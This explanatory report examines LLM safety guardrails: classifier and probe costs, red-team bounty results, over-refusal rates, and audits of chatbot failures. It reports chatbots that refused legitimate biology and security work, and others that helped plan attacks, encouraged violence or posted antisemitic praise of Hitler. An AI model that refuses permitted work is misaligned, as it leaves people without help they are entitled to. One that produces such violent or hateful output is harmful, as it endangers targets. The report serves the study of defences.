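In a bounty programme, 183 active participants also attacked the strict prototype by hand, spending an estimated 4,720 hours trying to get answers to ten prohibited questions for rewards of up to $15,000. None of their 113 reports contained answers to all ten with even half the detail an unguarded model gives. This result does not apply to the version with the 23.7% overhead, because that was a different system with different thresholds.

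In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to spend a week trying to get a model guarded by classifiers to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. Nobody fully succeeded in the first five days, but four participants then got answers to all eight questions, and Anthropic judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak. Unlike real attackers, the participants had an automatic grader that quickly told them whether an answer was good enough. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week so that people could study them.

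### Reading the question with the answer

Anthropic's next round of tests showed that the basic design could not detect harm that was apparent only from the request and answer together, because the input classifier checked only the request and the output classifier only the answer. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which checks the answer in the context of the request. This made the guardrail about 50% more expensive to run, because a larger model now had to process the answers too. The team then spent most of its effort on reducing the cost.

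| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 |
| Probe, then a classifier | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 |

The table compares the guardrails' costs with each other. The last system costs 3.5% as much as the first guardrail, and much less than 3.5% as much as running the model. A serious vulnerability is an attack that gets the model to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

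### Why escalation saves money

In the third system, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which decides whether to block them. The small classifier can afford to be suspicious, because a harmless exchange that it flags gets a second check instead of a refusal. If c₁ is the cost of the first check, c₂ the cost of the second and e the share of exchanges that need both, the average cost is

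c₁ + e × c₂

The small classifier costs about a third as much as the larger one and escalates about 10% of traffic. If the larger classifier's cost, c₂, is set to 1, the average cost is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43, less than half the cost of using the larger classifier on everything. A newer version of the larger classifier had already reduced the cost threefold, which accounts for part of the fall from 150 to 27.8.

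More than three quarters of the remaining cost came from the small classifier, so the next step was to replace it with something almost free. A model represents each token as long lists of numbers, called activations, which it uses to choose the next token and then normally discards. A linear probe is a formula that turns these numbers into an estimate of harm:

P(harmful) = σ(w · a + b)

Here a is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned in training, b is a constant, and σ is a function that converts any number into a value between 0 and 1. The model has already computed the activations, so the probe only needs to multiply and add. For Gemma 3 27B, a model that anyone can download, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier would need about 8 billion, or 21,000 times as many.

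Training the probe was harder than the formula suggests, because each training example had one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token so that it can stop an answer partway. An exchange that ends with instructions for a weapon may begin with a harmless greeting, and ordinary training would teach the probe to treat the greeting as suspicious. The researchers therefore gave the most weight to the tokens with the highest scores for harm. They also averaged the probe's scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would not stop an answer.

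In the final system, the probe escalates about 5.5% of traffic, so the cost is roughly 0 + 0.055 × 1 = 0.055. This is about an eighth of the previous system's 0.43, which matches the reduction that Cunningham and colleagues report. For escalated exchanges, the final score gives 55% of the weight to the probe and 45% to the classifier. This combination worked better than two ordinary classifiers, because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

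The saving depends on the traffic. The forum moderators who license the chatbot paste in abusive posts all day, so a first check for slurs might escalate nearly every exchange. With a small classifier as the first check, the average cost would be 0.33 + 1 = 1.33, a third more than sending everything to the larger one. The saving also depends on what the first check looks for. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two tiers, but its first classifier looks for a topic such as biology, while Anthropic's looks for signs of a jailbreak. A first check for biology would escalate a student's biology homework every time.

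Escalation also has a weakness, because an attack that the small classifier doesn't flag never reaches the better classifier. Cunningham and colleagues set the small classifier's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their own collection, but nobody can tune a threshold on attacks that don't exist yet.

### How much safer the cheaper system is

The last system has the lowest rate of vulnerabilities and the lowest cost, but that rate is based on one serious vulnerability found in 198,000 queries. If the system were exactly as vulnerable as the first, testers would still have found one or none about 15% of the time. The evidence that reading requests and answers together helps is somewhat better. Testers found 8 serious vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries to the three systems that do so, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the two designs were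 equally vulnerable, chance would produce a gap at least that large, in that direction, a little less than 5% of the time. Both calculations assume that every query was equally likely to expose a serious vulnerability, but the guarded model, half of the questions and the rewards changed between campaigns.

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the last system and found no attack that got it to answer all eight questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. They had found four such attacks against the separate classifiers. At that rate, the 198,000 queries sent to the last system would have turned up about one attack on average, and none about a third of the time. The result is encouraging, but the search was too short to show that universal jailbreaks have become rarer.

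Participants in the bounty programme also found no universal jailbreak for the small classifier backed by a larger one. Expert red-teamers working outside the programme did find one, though they needed substantial effort and automated tools, so a clean bounty result can be misleading. Cunningham and colleagues report no comparable expert result for the final system.

This protection covers only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so the classifiers are not designed to stop a slur or the leaflet about the neighbours. The chatbot company could write its own constitution that prohibits racist abuse and permits translation, history and moderation work, but it would have to train and test its own classifiers. It might also have to do without a probe, because it buys its model from another firm and may not have access to the activations.

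### One per cent or five

Anthropic estimates that the final system would require roughly 1% more computing if applied to the traffic of Claude Opus 4. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, writes in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* that classifiers against biological weapons account for close to 5% of total inference costs (the costs of running a model after training) in some models.

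Both statements can be true. Opus 4 was a large, expensive model, and the same guardrail adds a larger percentage to the cost of a cheaper one. For example, a guardrail that costs £1 per thousand conversations adds 1% to a model that costs £100 and 5% to one that costs £20. Amodei is also describing classifiers already in use, which may include older versions. If the first guardrail added 23.7%, a system at 27.8% of its cost would add about 6.6%, and one at 3.5% of its cost would add about 0.8%. These results are close to the two published figures, so those figures may describe different generations of guardrail. This is only a guess, because the 23.7% came from another pair of models and neither source breaks down its costs.

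For a company that spends £1 million a year on computing, the difference is between £10,000 and about £50,000. Amodei writes that classifiers cut into Anthropic's margins and that nothing requires companies to keep them, so he fears that competitors will remove theirs to save money. They have much less reason to do so when the cost is 1% than when it is 23.7%. That cost also covers only one group of dangers. A company that wanted equally thorough checks for fraud, cyberattacks and incitement might have to pay for several classifiers.

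### What other researchers measured

Anthropic measured its own product, so outside measurements are a useful comparison, although they come from smaller models. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven published defences on six open models and measured their overhead on three of the models. SmoothLLM, which alters the user's prompt and runs the model several times, had the highest overhead. On Llama 3.1 8B, it increased response time and energy use by more than 400%, and the share of unsafe requests that the model accepted fell from 7.5% to 7%. SmoothLLM is designed to resist jailbreaks and these were plain requests, so the comparison is a little unfair to it.

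A simple rule that blocks text with improbable sequences of words achieved the same 7% with almost no extra computation, but it also refused over 40% of harmless everyday requests. Of the eleven defences, Self-Defend was best at blocking unsafe requests on most of the models, and its main drawback was also refusing harmless requests rather than needing extra computation. Comparing guardrails by computation alone would therefore lead to poor choices.

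Some newer guardrails write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, which makes them more accurate but can take several hundred words per verdict. In *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning*, Sai, Wen and Chen (2026) trained a guardrail to replace the written reasoning with six internal steps. They first taught it to reason in words, then removed the written steps one at a time as training continued. It ran 12.9 times as fast as the version that writes its reasoning and used 22.4 times fewer tokens, with about the same average accuracy over ten tests. However, moderators would have no explanation to read when it blocks a post, which could make complaints harder to handle.

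The cheapest approach avoids large models for most traffic. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?*, built a three-stage pipeline. Fixed rules look for known patterns, then a program that runs on ordinary processors examines how often words occur, and a small neural model on a graphics processor (GPU) handles the uncertain cases. They scored the pipeline by F1, which combines precision (the share of blocked prompts that were attacks) and recall (the share of attacks that were blocked).

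F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect filter has an F1 score of 1. A filter that blocks 90 of 100 attacks and also blocks 10 harmless prompts has a precision and recall of 0.9, so its F1 is also 0.9.

Majhi and colleagues' pipeline scored 0.91 when the test prompts came from the same nine collections as the training prompts, but only 0.48 when they trained it on four collections and tested it on the other five. Sending more of the uncertain cases to the neural model raised the score only to 0.57, because most of the errors were cases the word-counting stage was confident about. It confidently classified 72% of the unfamiliar attacks as harmless, so they never reached the neural model. A company that tested the filter only on familiar attacks would not have noticed this weakness of escalation.

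F1 can also mislead here, because 97% of the unfamiliar prompts were attacks. A filter that blocked everything would have scored 0.985 on them. The neural model alone scored 0.981, but its precision and recall imply that it also blocked about 41 of the 100 harmless prompts. The unfamiliar test clearly shows that the cheap stage misses new attacks, but it is much weaker evidence of how well the expensive stage would handle ordinary users' prompts.

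The pipeline saved money but not time. Majhi and colleagues estimate that a million requests cost $2.77 with the best word-counting program, $6.80 with the small neural model and $13.54 with a larger one, Gemma 2B. On the unfamiliar prompts, the pipeline cost about half as much as the small neural model alone. On familiar prompts, the pipeline took about 33 milliseconds per request, while the small neural model took 24.

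These prices include only the time a server spends on requests. At 24 milliseconds each, a million requests would keep a graphics server busy for less than seven hours. The chatbot company can't know when a user will write, so it might rent the server all year, at $1.006 an hour, or about $8,800. An ordinary server would cost about $1,800 a year. By choosing the ordinary server, a small company would probably save thousands of dollars a year, rather than a few dollars per million requests, unless it can share a server with other firms.

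### Upkeep

A guardrail also needs maintenance, because attackers change their methods. Sharma and colleagues designed the constitution partly to allow for this. When testers find a new kind of attack, staff can add to the constitution, generate new examples and retrain the classifiers without waiting for real cases to accumulate. Sharma and colleagues warn that a classifier can improve overall while becoming weaker against one type of jailbreak, so staff then have to check that the older attacks still fail.

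Automated tests make guardrail testing cheaper but cannot replace human testers. Cunningham and colleagues found that developers who rely only on synthetic tests can end up with classifiers that do well on those tests but poorly elsewhere. Testers also need to attack the whole product. During the first bounty programme, researchers traced an apparent universal jailbreak to a software error. The output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but the system then sent the user up to 128 more tokens.

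Anthropic needs a new probe for each model it guards this way, because a probe's weights fit the activations of one particular model. Training a probe is cheap, but testing it against skilled attackers is expensive. The first bounty programme paid out $95,000, and later ones offered up to $35,000 for a single report. If the chatbot company hired testers at £50 an hour for the 1,736 hours that people spent testing Anthropic's last system, it would pay about £87,000. On a computing budget of £1 million, a guardrail that adds 1% costs £10,000 a year, so the testing would cost nearly nine times as much. The company would have to consider paying for it again whenever its supplier replaced the model.

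New languages are harder to budget for. Sharma and colleagues translated their synthetic examples into other languages, which works reasonably well for chemistry because the names of chemicals and procedures have direct equivalents. Slurs often don't, so people who know Polish would have to compile a list of Polish slurs and judge which uses are jokes, quotations or abuse. Labelling 1,000 Polish outputs would again take two annotators more than 200 hours, and so would labelling 1,000 in Tagalog. After retraining, the company would also have to repeat its English tests, because the new examples could have changed how the classifier scores English.

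## Legitimate requests that guardrails refuse

When the chatbot company repeats its English tests after retraining, it needs to include harmless requests, because a classifier that blocks everything would catch every slur. A false positive is a harmless request or answer that a guardrail blocks. Over-refusal is a system's tendency to decline legitimate requests, whether the classifier or the model itself causes it.

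### The cut-off

A classifier gives each exchange a score, for instance between 0 and 1, and the company blocks everything above a cut-off. Suppose the leaflet against the neighbours' religion scores 0.9, a historian's request to transcribe a 1930s pamphlet scores 0.6, and a carefully worded call to attack the mosque scores 0.5. A cut-off of 0.7 allows both the historian's request and the call to attack, while a cut-off of 0.4 blocks all three. No cut-off would block the call to attack and allow the historian's request, because the classifier scored the historian's request higher. Moving the cut-off only trades one kind of error for the other, though better training might correct the scores.

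*0%, 45%, or 99%* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) measured how often two published classifiers block harmful and harmless prompts. WildGuard blocked all 100 harmful prompts in the test, but also 78 of 100 harmless prompts that other researchers had selected because they look dangerous, and 13 of 100 ordinary harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 blocked 81 of the harmful prompts, 10 of the dangerous-looking ones and 1 of the ordinary ones. A company choosing between these classifiers would face the same trade-off as one choosing between two settings of a single classifier. With WildGuard, it would block 19 more of every 100 harmful prompts, but also 12 more of every 100 ordinary harmless ones.

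### Why most blocks can be mistakes

Even a very low false-positive rate produces many mistakes when violations are rare. Suppose a large service handles 10 million exchanges a day, of which 100 are violations, and its classifier catches 95% of them.

| | False-positive rate of 0.05% | False-positive rate of 0.38% |
|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 95 | 95 |
| Harmless exchanges blocked | about 5,000 | about 38,000 |
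| Share of blocks that are correct | 1.9% | 0.25% |
| Harmless blocks per violation caught | 53 | 400 |

The traffic is invented, but the two rates are similar to published figures for Anthropic's classifiers against weapons. On 5,000 real conversations, Sharma and colleagues found that adding classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points. That is only about 19 conversations, so the true increase could be noticeably higher or lower. Cunningham and colleagues reported that their final system refused 0.05% of real traffic. In both figures, refusals of ordinary traffic count as mistakes, which is reasonable as long as nearly all of that traffic is harmless.

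The share of correct blocks depends on the users as much as on the classifier. If 10,000 of the day's exchanges were violations, the same classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.05% would catch 9,500 of them, and about 66% of its blocks would be correct. A company therefore can't expect a classifier that works well on a forum full of abuse to have the same share of correct blocks on a homework service.

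Whether it is acceptable to block 53 harmless requests for each harmful one caught depends on the harm prevented. Anthropic argues that biological attacks deserve particular concern because a virus could spread far beyond its first target, and cheaper genetic material and standard laboratory kits have removed some of the practical obstacles. A company that accepts this argument might tolerate blocking 400 harmless requests for each biological weapons request caught, but the same ratio would be hard to justify for a slur that one person reads.

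The average ratio can also make a stricter cut-off look better than it is. Suppose the company lowers the cut-off on a single classifier, which raises the false-positive rate from 0.05% to 0.38% and the number of violations caught from 95 to 99. The classifier now blocks an average of 384 harmless requests for each violation it catches. But the change added 33,000 harmless blocks for four more catches, or 8,250 for each additional catch. This ratio for the additional catches is the relevant one when a company decides whether to tighten a guardrail.

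False positives are also unevenly distributed. If biologists account for 50,000 of the 10 million exchanges and half of the 5,000 false positives, the guardrail wrongly blocks 5% of their exchanges. A biologist who sends 20 requests a day would have about one blocked daily, while most other users would never see a refusal.

### Who bears the cost

In July 2026, users of Claude Fable 5 complained that Anthropic's model flagged school-level biology. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) collected their posts, which also mentioned mitochondria and unanswered questions in cancer research. The user who asked about mitochondria received a basic answer with a warning. These posts can't establish how often this happens, since people rarely post questions that get a normal answer. But Anthropic said in a product notice that the safeguards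 were "intentionally broad right now" and might flag safe, routine work in biology, coding and cybersecurity. It said that broad safeguards let it offer its most advanced capabilities sooner.

In a more serious reported case, Claude's restrictions blocked researchers at the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) who were working with pathogen information during a hantavirus outbreak, according to The Next Web's *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found*, which draws on reporting by the Wall Street Journal. The article does not specify how many researchers were affected, what they asked or how long the problem lasted, and it includes no response from Anthropic about the case. The notice in Fable 5 is a general explanation and does not mention the CDC.

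The outbreak was probably the one on the cruise ship Hondius, the subject of Bloomberg Government's *CDC Takes Back Seat as Hantavirus Tests US Health Response* (2026). In the same month, May 2026, the Hacker News user pell shared a notice from Claude in the thread *Claude Flags Hantavirus Vaccine Questions as Security Risk*. The notice offered to continue the chat with an older model, Sonnet 4. An anonymous post can't confirm what happened at the CDC, but it makes the report more plausible because it suggests that the filters were reacting to ordinary questions about the virus. Bloomberg Government described the CDC as unusually quiet during the outbreak, but that is not evidence that Claude's refusals slowed the agency's response.

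Security researchers have a similar problem, because defenders who want to repair a flaw and attackers who want to exploit it both start by asking where it is. Scientific American's *The U.S. restricted Anthropic’s powerful Fable model* describes this as a dilemma at the heart of AI security. In June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and its less restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both models for everyone. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reported that experts feared companies would now remove abilities that defenders already rely on. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist, argued that any fix would make the model less useful to defenders.

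For the chatbot company, the equivalent users are people who work with abusive language or have been its targets. A woman might paste in her neighbour's messages, which are full of slurs, and ask for help with a complaint to the police. If an input classifier blocks her request, nobody is safer, because she has already read the messages. Forum moderators and historians of propaganda submit such texts every day, so the overall false-positive rate is a poor guide to how often they will be refused. WildGuard, for instance, blocked harmless prompts that looked dangerous six times as often as ordinary harmless prompts. Speakers of African American English may also be refused more often if the company trained its classifier on labels with the dialect bias that Sap and colleagues found.

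Sometimes nobody can tell whether a block was a mistake. In September 2026, Anthropic published a report on misuse that included five cases of biological research. According to Common Dreams' *Anthropic Report Says Company Blocked Possible Use of AI Model*, the company suspected these researchers of having links to the government or military of a country it had banned, of trying to hide their location and identity, or both. Anthropic found no concrete instance of a scientist with harmful aims and accepted that the work might have been beneficial, but it closed the accounts as a precaution.

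One user wanted help with a grant application for experiments that would make a virus more harmful. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, "What we don't know is if the research was meant to be weaponised." The worked example assumed that somebody could sort every exchange into violations and harmless requests. When the purpose of a request is unclear, as it was here, the company would have to report it in a third category, or its false-positive rate would depend on how it chose to count such requests.

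### What benchmarks measure

Over-refusal benchmarks measure the share of harmless prompts that a system refuses. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (Zhang et al.) uses two sets of such prompts. One has 1,000 everyday requests from real users. The other has 200 safe prompts from the XSTest benchmark that contain sensitive words, like a question about how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Refusals were consistently more common on XSTest, so an over-refusal rate means little without a description of the prompts.

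Self-Defend, the strictest defence, makes the model examine a request before answering it. On Gemma 2 9B, a small open model, it reduced the share of unsafe prompts accepted from 11% to zero, but the model then fully refused more than half of the safe XSTest prompts. At the other extreme, a defence that paraphrases each request caused few refusals of safe prompts, but on Llama 3.1 8B it raised the share of unsafe prompts accepted from 7.5% with no defence to 31.5%. Self-Defend also substantially reduced accuracy on test questions in fields such as health and law, so a strict defence may worsen the answers that users do receive, an effect that refusal rates don't measure.

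A company that wants to reduce refusals first has to know whether they come from the guardrail or from the model it guards. When a guardrail blocks a request, it replaces the model's answer with a fixed message, so Zhang, Guan and colleagues counted exact copies of that message as the guardrail's refusals. They used another model to identify the guarded model's own refusals among the remaining answers.

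One test used 100 disguised harmful prompts for each combination of model and disguise. The guardrail, WildGuard, blocked 28 to 30 of each hundred, and the models declined another 34 to 44 on their own. The guardrail was therefore responsible for only 41% to 45% of the refusals. Its share fell to 0% when the harmful text was in a part of the input it could not read. It rose to 99% when the testers gave it the original wording behind the disguise, which no guardrail in real use would have. The total number of refusals alone would not distinguish between these three situations.

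The same count on harmless prompts would help the chatbot company decide what to change. If most of the historian's refusals come from the classifier, the company can retrain the classifier or raise its cut-off. If they come from the model, neither measure will help, and the company may have to ask its supplier for a different model.

Zhang, Guan and colleagues also found a configuration that achieved safety through refusal. On Google's Gemini models, it had the best safety score but refused between 74% and 100% of comparable harmless requests, which they describe as close to refusing everything. If a company published only the safety score, its guardrail would seem the best in the comparison, although hardly anyone could use the product.

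These percentages do not estimate how often users of a commercial service have legitimate requests refused, because researchers choose many of the prompts to be difficult and most of the samples are small. Llama Guard 3 blocked one of the 100 ordinary prompts it was tested on, which is consistent with a true rate from about 0.03% to 5%. In the worked example, that range would mean between 3,000 and 500,000 harmless exchanges blocked every day. To choose a cut-off, a company needs to test on thousands of exchanges from its own traffic, with separate results for the groups most likely to be refused.

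### Partial answers and weaker models

A system can answer the safe part of a request instead of refusing all of it. If a user wants a leaflet against the neighbours' religion because of late-night noise, the chatbot could decline the leaflet and offer a letter to the council about the noise. Staff have to decide what such answers may contain and test them as carefully as refusals, and users still don't get everything they asked for. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* counts a partial refusal of a safe prompt as over-refusal, so partial answers might help users without improving a company's score.

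Anthropic has used a related approach in which a weaker model answers. Malwarebytes' *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 “abruptly disabled” after US gov. ban* reports the company's statement that Fable 5 passes queries on some topics to Claude Opus 4.8. The reasoning is that a less capable model can do less damage. The New York Times reported that Anthropic's older models could not yet meaningfully assist dangerous biological research in its 2025 evaluations, and that the company tightened its safeguards because its newer models were more capable. But the weaker model may be too weak to help a researcher with a difficult question.

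Users also object when a company limits a model without telling them. Goldman (2026), in *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5*, reported that Anthropic changed course after AI researchers and developers accused it of "secret sabotage". Someone who doesn't know about a limit may blame their own method for a poor result, or misjudge the model in a published comparison. A visible notice avoids this, but it lets an attacker see which requests triggered the filter.

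Leong (2026), in *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude*, relays Klein's view that people rarely ask for a weapon outright and that the danger comes from specialised help given in small steps. According to Leong, the latest models, such as Fable 5, refuse all dual-use biology questions (those with both beneficial and harmful applications). This blocks the small steps, but it also denies help to everyone who asks for legitimate reasons.

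### Verified access for professionals

A company can instead check who its users are and apply looser rules to those it trusts. The Star's *AI bots told scientists how to make biological weapons* (2026) reports that the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who has consulted for Anthropic and OpenAI, wants the industry to restrict more biological information to approved users. Anthropic already divides access this way. DW, the German broadcaster, described Fable 5 as widely available and Mythos 5 as mostly restricted to vetted organisations. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* reports that there are 150 of these organisations, all working on defence, in a programme called Project Glasswing.

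In the worked example with 5,000 false positives, exempting the biologists would halve the number of harmless exchanges blocked, but the company would have to pay staff to check applicants. If each application took two hours of staff time at £40 an hour, 10,000 applications would cost £800,000, and the company would need to repeat some checks as people changed jobs. The CDC is easy to identify and a company could approve it before the next outbreak, but a freelance security researcher or a student at a little-known university might wait weeks or never qualify. A list of 150 organisations leaves out most of the people who maintain software.

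A credential is also weak evidence of intent. In its misuse report, as quoted by Common Dreams, Anthropic warns that sophisticated actors use the dual-use nature of biology to maintain "plausible deniability". The people in the report's five biology cases were researchers, and some might have passed a credential check. If 5 of the 100 daily violations came from exempt accounts, the classifier would catch about 90 instead of 95. Those five violations could be the most dangerous, because trained scientists are better able to act on what they learn. A company can reduce this risk by continuing to monitor approved accounts or by lifting restrictions only for the work a user has described, but both measures make the scheme more expensive and intrusive.

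### Appeals

Users who can't obtain verified access could still ask a person to review a blocked request. If users appealed 10% of the 5,000 daily false positives, and each review took six minutes, the company would need 50 hours of staff time a day. At a false-positive rate of 0.38%, the same share of appeals would take 380 hours a day. The company could also use reviewers' decisions as labelled examples to retrain the classifier, so part of the spending would go towards improving it. A feedback button costs much less and can supply similar examples, but users who click it don't get a decision on their request.

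Appeals work best when a reviewer can judge the request from its wording, as is often the case for the woman with the abusive messages. They work badly when the decision depends on the user's purpose, because the reviewer sees the same grant application that Klein's team could not interpret. Reviewers also have to read private conversations, which may deter the people with the strongest case, such as a victim of abuse or a scientist with unpublished results. Attackers can appeal too, and giving reasons for each decision would help them work out what the company permits. But if the company gave no reasons, the historian would not know how to word the next request.

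## What jailbreaks and failed refusals show about guardrails

A guardrail that refuses to help a historian study hate speech can still let another user generate a hateful leaflet. When hateful output gets through, the chatbot company has to find out how, because a slur that a user extracted on the fortieth attempt needs a different fix from one that appeared in reply to a simple question.

### Three kinds of failure

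Sometimes a model complies with a harmful request even without a jailbreak. For example, a user asks for a leaflet that calls for violence against their neighbours, and the chatbot writes it. In such cases, either the refusal training did not cover that kind of request or the developer never meant the model to refuse it.

In a jailbreak, a user changes approach after a chatbot refuses a request, and the chatbot then writes what it had refused to write. The guardrail blocks one form of the request but fails on another.

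The provider's own instructions can also cause the output. Companies add instructions, called a system prompt, to the start of every chatbot conversation. If an employee edits the system prompt to make the chatbot blunter, the chatbot may insult a customer who only asked about opening hours.

| Failure | Typical sign in the logs | Likely repair |
|---|---|---|
| Compliance with a plain request | A harmful answer to an undisguised request | More refusal training, or a filter for the topic |
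| Jailbreak | Refusals before the harmful answer, or a disguised request | Retraining on the new attack, limits on repeated attempts |
| Provider's instructions | A sudden rise among ordinary users after an update | Undoing the update, testing the next one before release |

Outsiders often see only a screenshot of the final answer. Without the rest of the conversation and the system prompt, they can't tell which kind of failure produced it.

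### Grok's antisemitic posts

Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (now SpaceXAI), answers users publicly on the social network X. In July 2025 it praised Adolf Hitler and made broad generalisations about people with Jewish surnames. xAI apologised and blamed an update to software "upstream" of the bot, according to The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy*. The company said that outdated code had made Grok susceptible for 16 hours to existing posts on X, including extremist ones, and that the underlying language model was not the cause. The Post Millennial's *Grok apologizes for update that spawned antisemitic, racist posts* (2025) quotes more of the statement, in which xAI dates the update to about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and says it unexpectedly brought back "deprecated instructions".

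On this account, the provider's own instructions caused the failure. Musk had said instead that Grok was too compliant with users' prompts and too easy to manipulate, which would make at least some of the posts jailbreaks. In that case, xAI would have needed to train Grok to resist manipulation, and removing old code would not have helped much.

Independent evidence suggests that instructions played a role. In *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*, Czopek (2025) reports that xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling it not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims, and that the antisemitic posts came afterwards. But Czopek also thinks that Grok's training and the material it collects probably contributed. xAI's statement doesn't explain why old instructions and extremist posts were enough to make this model praise Hitler. Engineers could investigate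 by giving the same instructions and posts to several models. If only Grok produced the abuse, its training would be part of the cause.

A faulty update can also make a good test result out of date, because the test correctly measured the earlier version of the system. The chatbot company has a million conversations a year, or about 1,800 in 16 hours. If an update made 5% of conversations abusive and the company took 16 hours to withdraw it, the chatbot would produce about 90 slurs in that time, nearly as many as the 100 it normally produces in a year without a filter. It would exceed a limit of ten slurs a year in under two hours.

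xAI's first response, as Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025) reported, was to remove posts and to "ban hate speech before Grok posts on X". A check on finished answers is a sensible defence here, because it can work even when the instructions are wrong. The need for one was hardly news in 2025, nine years after Microsoft had withdrawn its chatbot Tay because users got it to post racist messages.

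xAI had also had earlier warnings. When Grok brought up "white genocide" in conversations, the company blamed an employee who had changed the system prompt without authorisation, according to *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing "white genocide" into conversations*. It promised constant monitoring, publication of the system prompt, and controls on who could edit it. In that case, as in one from February 2025, users of X noticed the problem first. Controls on editing would not necessarily stop an approved software update from bringing old instructions back. A test suite that runs after every change, whoever made it, would have had a better chance of catching both faults.

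### An audit of hateful answers

Audits look systematically for incidents like this, which otherwise become known because somebody happens to see them. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL, 2026), an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, tested ChatGPT, Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini, Grok and Llama in more than 25,000 chats on 37 subtopics, with human and AI evaluators. It found that the models differed substantially in how well they detected and countered antisemitic and extremist content, and that Claude did best. According to JNS's *Early enough to stop artificial intelligence from having social media's Jew-hatred problem*, the chats took place between August and October 2025, so they began after Grok's faulty update.

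The failures in this audit probably occurred mostly on plain requests, since the index measures how models respond to hateful content, not how hard it is to break down a refusal. But a low score does not necessarily mean that a model produced hatred. A chatbot that explained a conspiracy theory neutrally, without rebutting it, might score badly on "countering" it and still obey its company's rule against slurs and incitement. The index also covers bias against Zionism, and people disagree about which criticism of Zionism is antisemitic, so readers who draw that line differently from the index would want to see the results for those subtopics separately.

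If the ADL spread its chats evenly, each model had about 113 chats on each subtopic. By the rule of three, even zero failures on a subtopic would only show that the failure rate there is below about 2.7%. The audit is large enough to find common weaknesses, but it could easily miss a slur that appears once in 10,000 conversations.

### Plain requests for help with violence

The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, and the broadcaster CNN tested whether chatbots would help plan attacks. According to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*, the researchers created accounts posing as 13-year-old boys and tried ten chatbots in 18 scenarios, including school shootings and synagogue bombings. Nine scenarios were set in the United States and nine in Ireland, and the tests ran from 5 November to 11 December 2025. Each scenario had two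 prompts about locations and two about weapons, according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that republishes news. That makes 72 responses per chatbot and 720 in all.

According to the Center's key findings, reproduced in beSpacific's *Killer Apps*, researchers posed as teenagers planning an attack and then asked about targets and weapons. They signalled their intent openly, so any chatbot that helped was complying with a plain request. Results varied widely among the chatbots, and Kaun (2026), who presented them for the Center, reports that eight of the ten assisted in more than half of the tests.

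| Chatbot | Result |
|---|---|
| Perplexity | Assisted in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Assisted in 97% |
| Snapchat's My AI | Refused in 54% |
| Claude | Refused in 68%, discouraged the user in 76% |
| Character.AI | Encouraged violence in seven cases |

The refusal rates come from HuffPost Greece's *Έρευνα* and the other figures from Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. In one of the seven cases where Character.AI encouraged violence, it suggested using a gun on a health insurance company's chief executive. This is worse than giving an address, because the chatbot supplies a motive as well as information. If Character.AI gave 72 responses, as the other chatbots did, it encouraged violence in about one in ten.

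Based on the reported percentages, Claude discouraged users from violence in 55 of 72 responses and refused in 49, so in at least six cases it advised against violence without refusing the request. According to Security Management, Microsoft's Copilot wrote "I need to be careful here" and then gave detailed advice about rifles. A scoring program that searched for cautious phrases would count that answer as a guardrail success.

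With 72 responses per chatbot, chance could explain the difference between 54% and 68%, but not the difference between Claude and Perplexity. Each sample also provides less information than 72 independent responses would, because a chatbot that answers one question in a scenario will probably answer the other three. Gizmodo's *AI Chatbots Are Mostly Helpful When Planning Public Acts of Violence* calls the findings limited in scope and statistical rigour, though still striking.

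Kaun concludes that Claude's results prove guardrails are technically possible and that most companies choose not to use them. Her first claim is fair, at least for requests like these. Whether other companies could match the results without unacceptable drawbacks also depends on how many harmless questions a stricter chatbot would refuse. Testers could measure this by asking about the same buildings and rifles without any hint of violence. A chatbot that refused those questions too would be applying a broad ban on the subject, which would deny help to hunters and to new pupils who need a campus map.

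Meta replied that it had strong protections and "took immediate steps to fix the issue identified", according to an AFP report in TAG24's *Happy (and safe) shooting!*. A company can quickly fix how its system answers the questions in a published test, so testers need new questions to find out whether it has fixed the underlying weakness.

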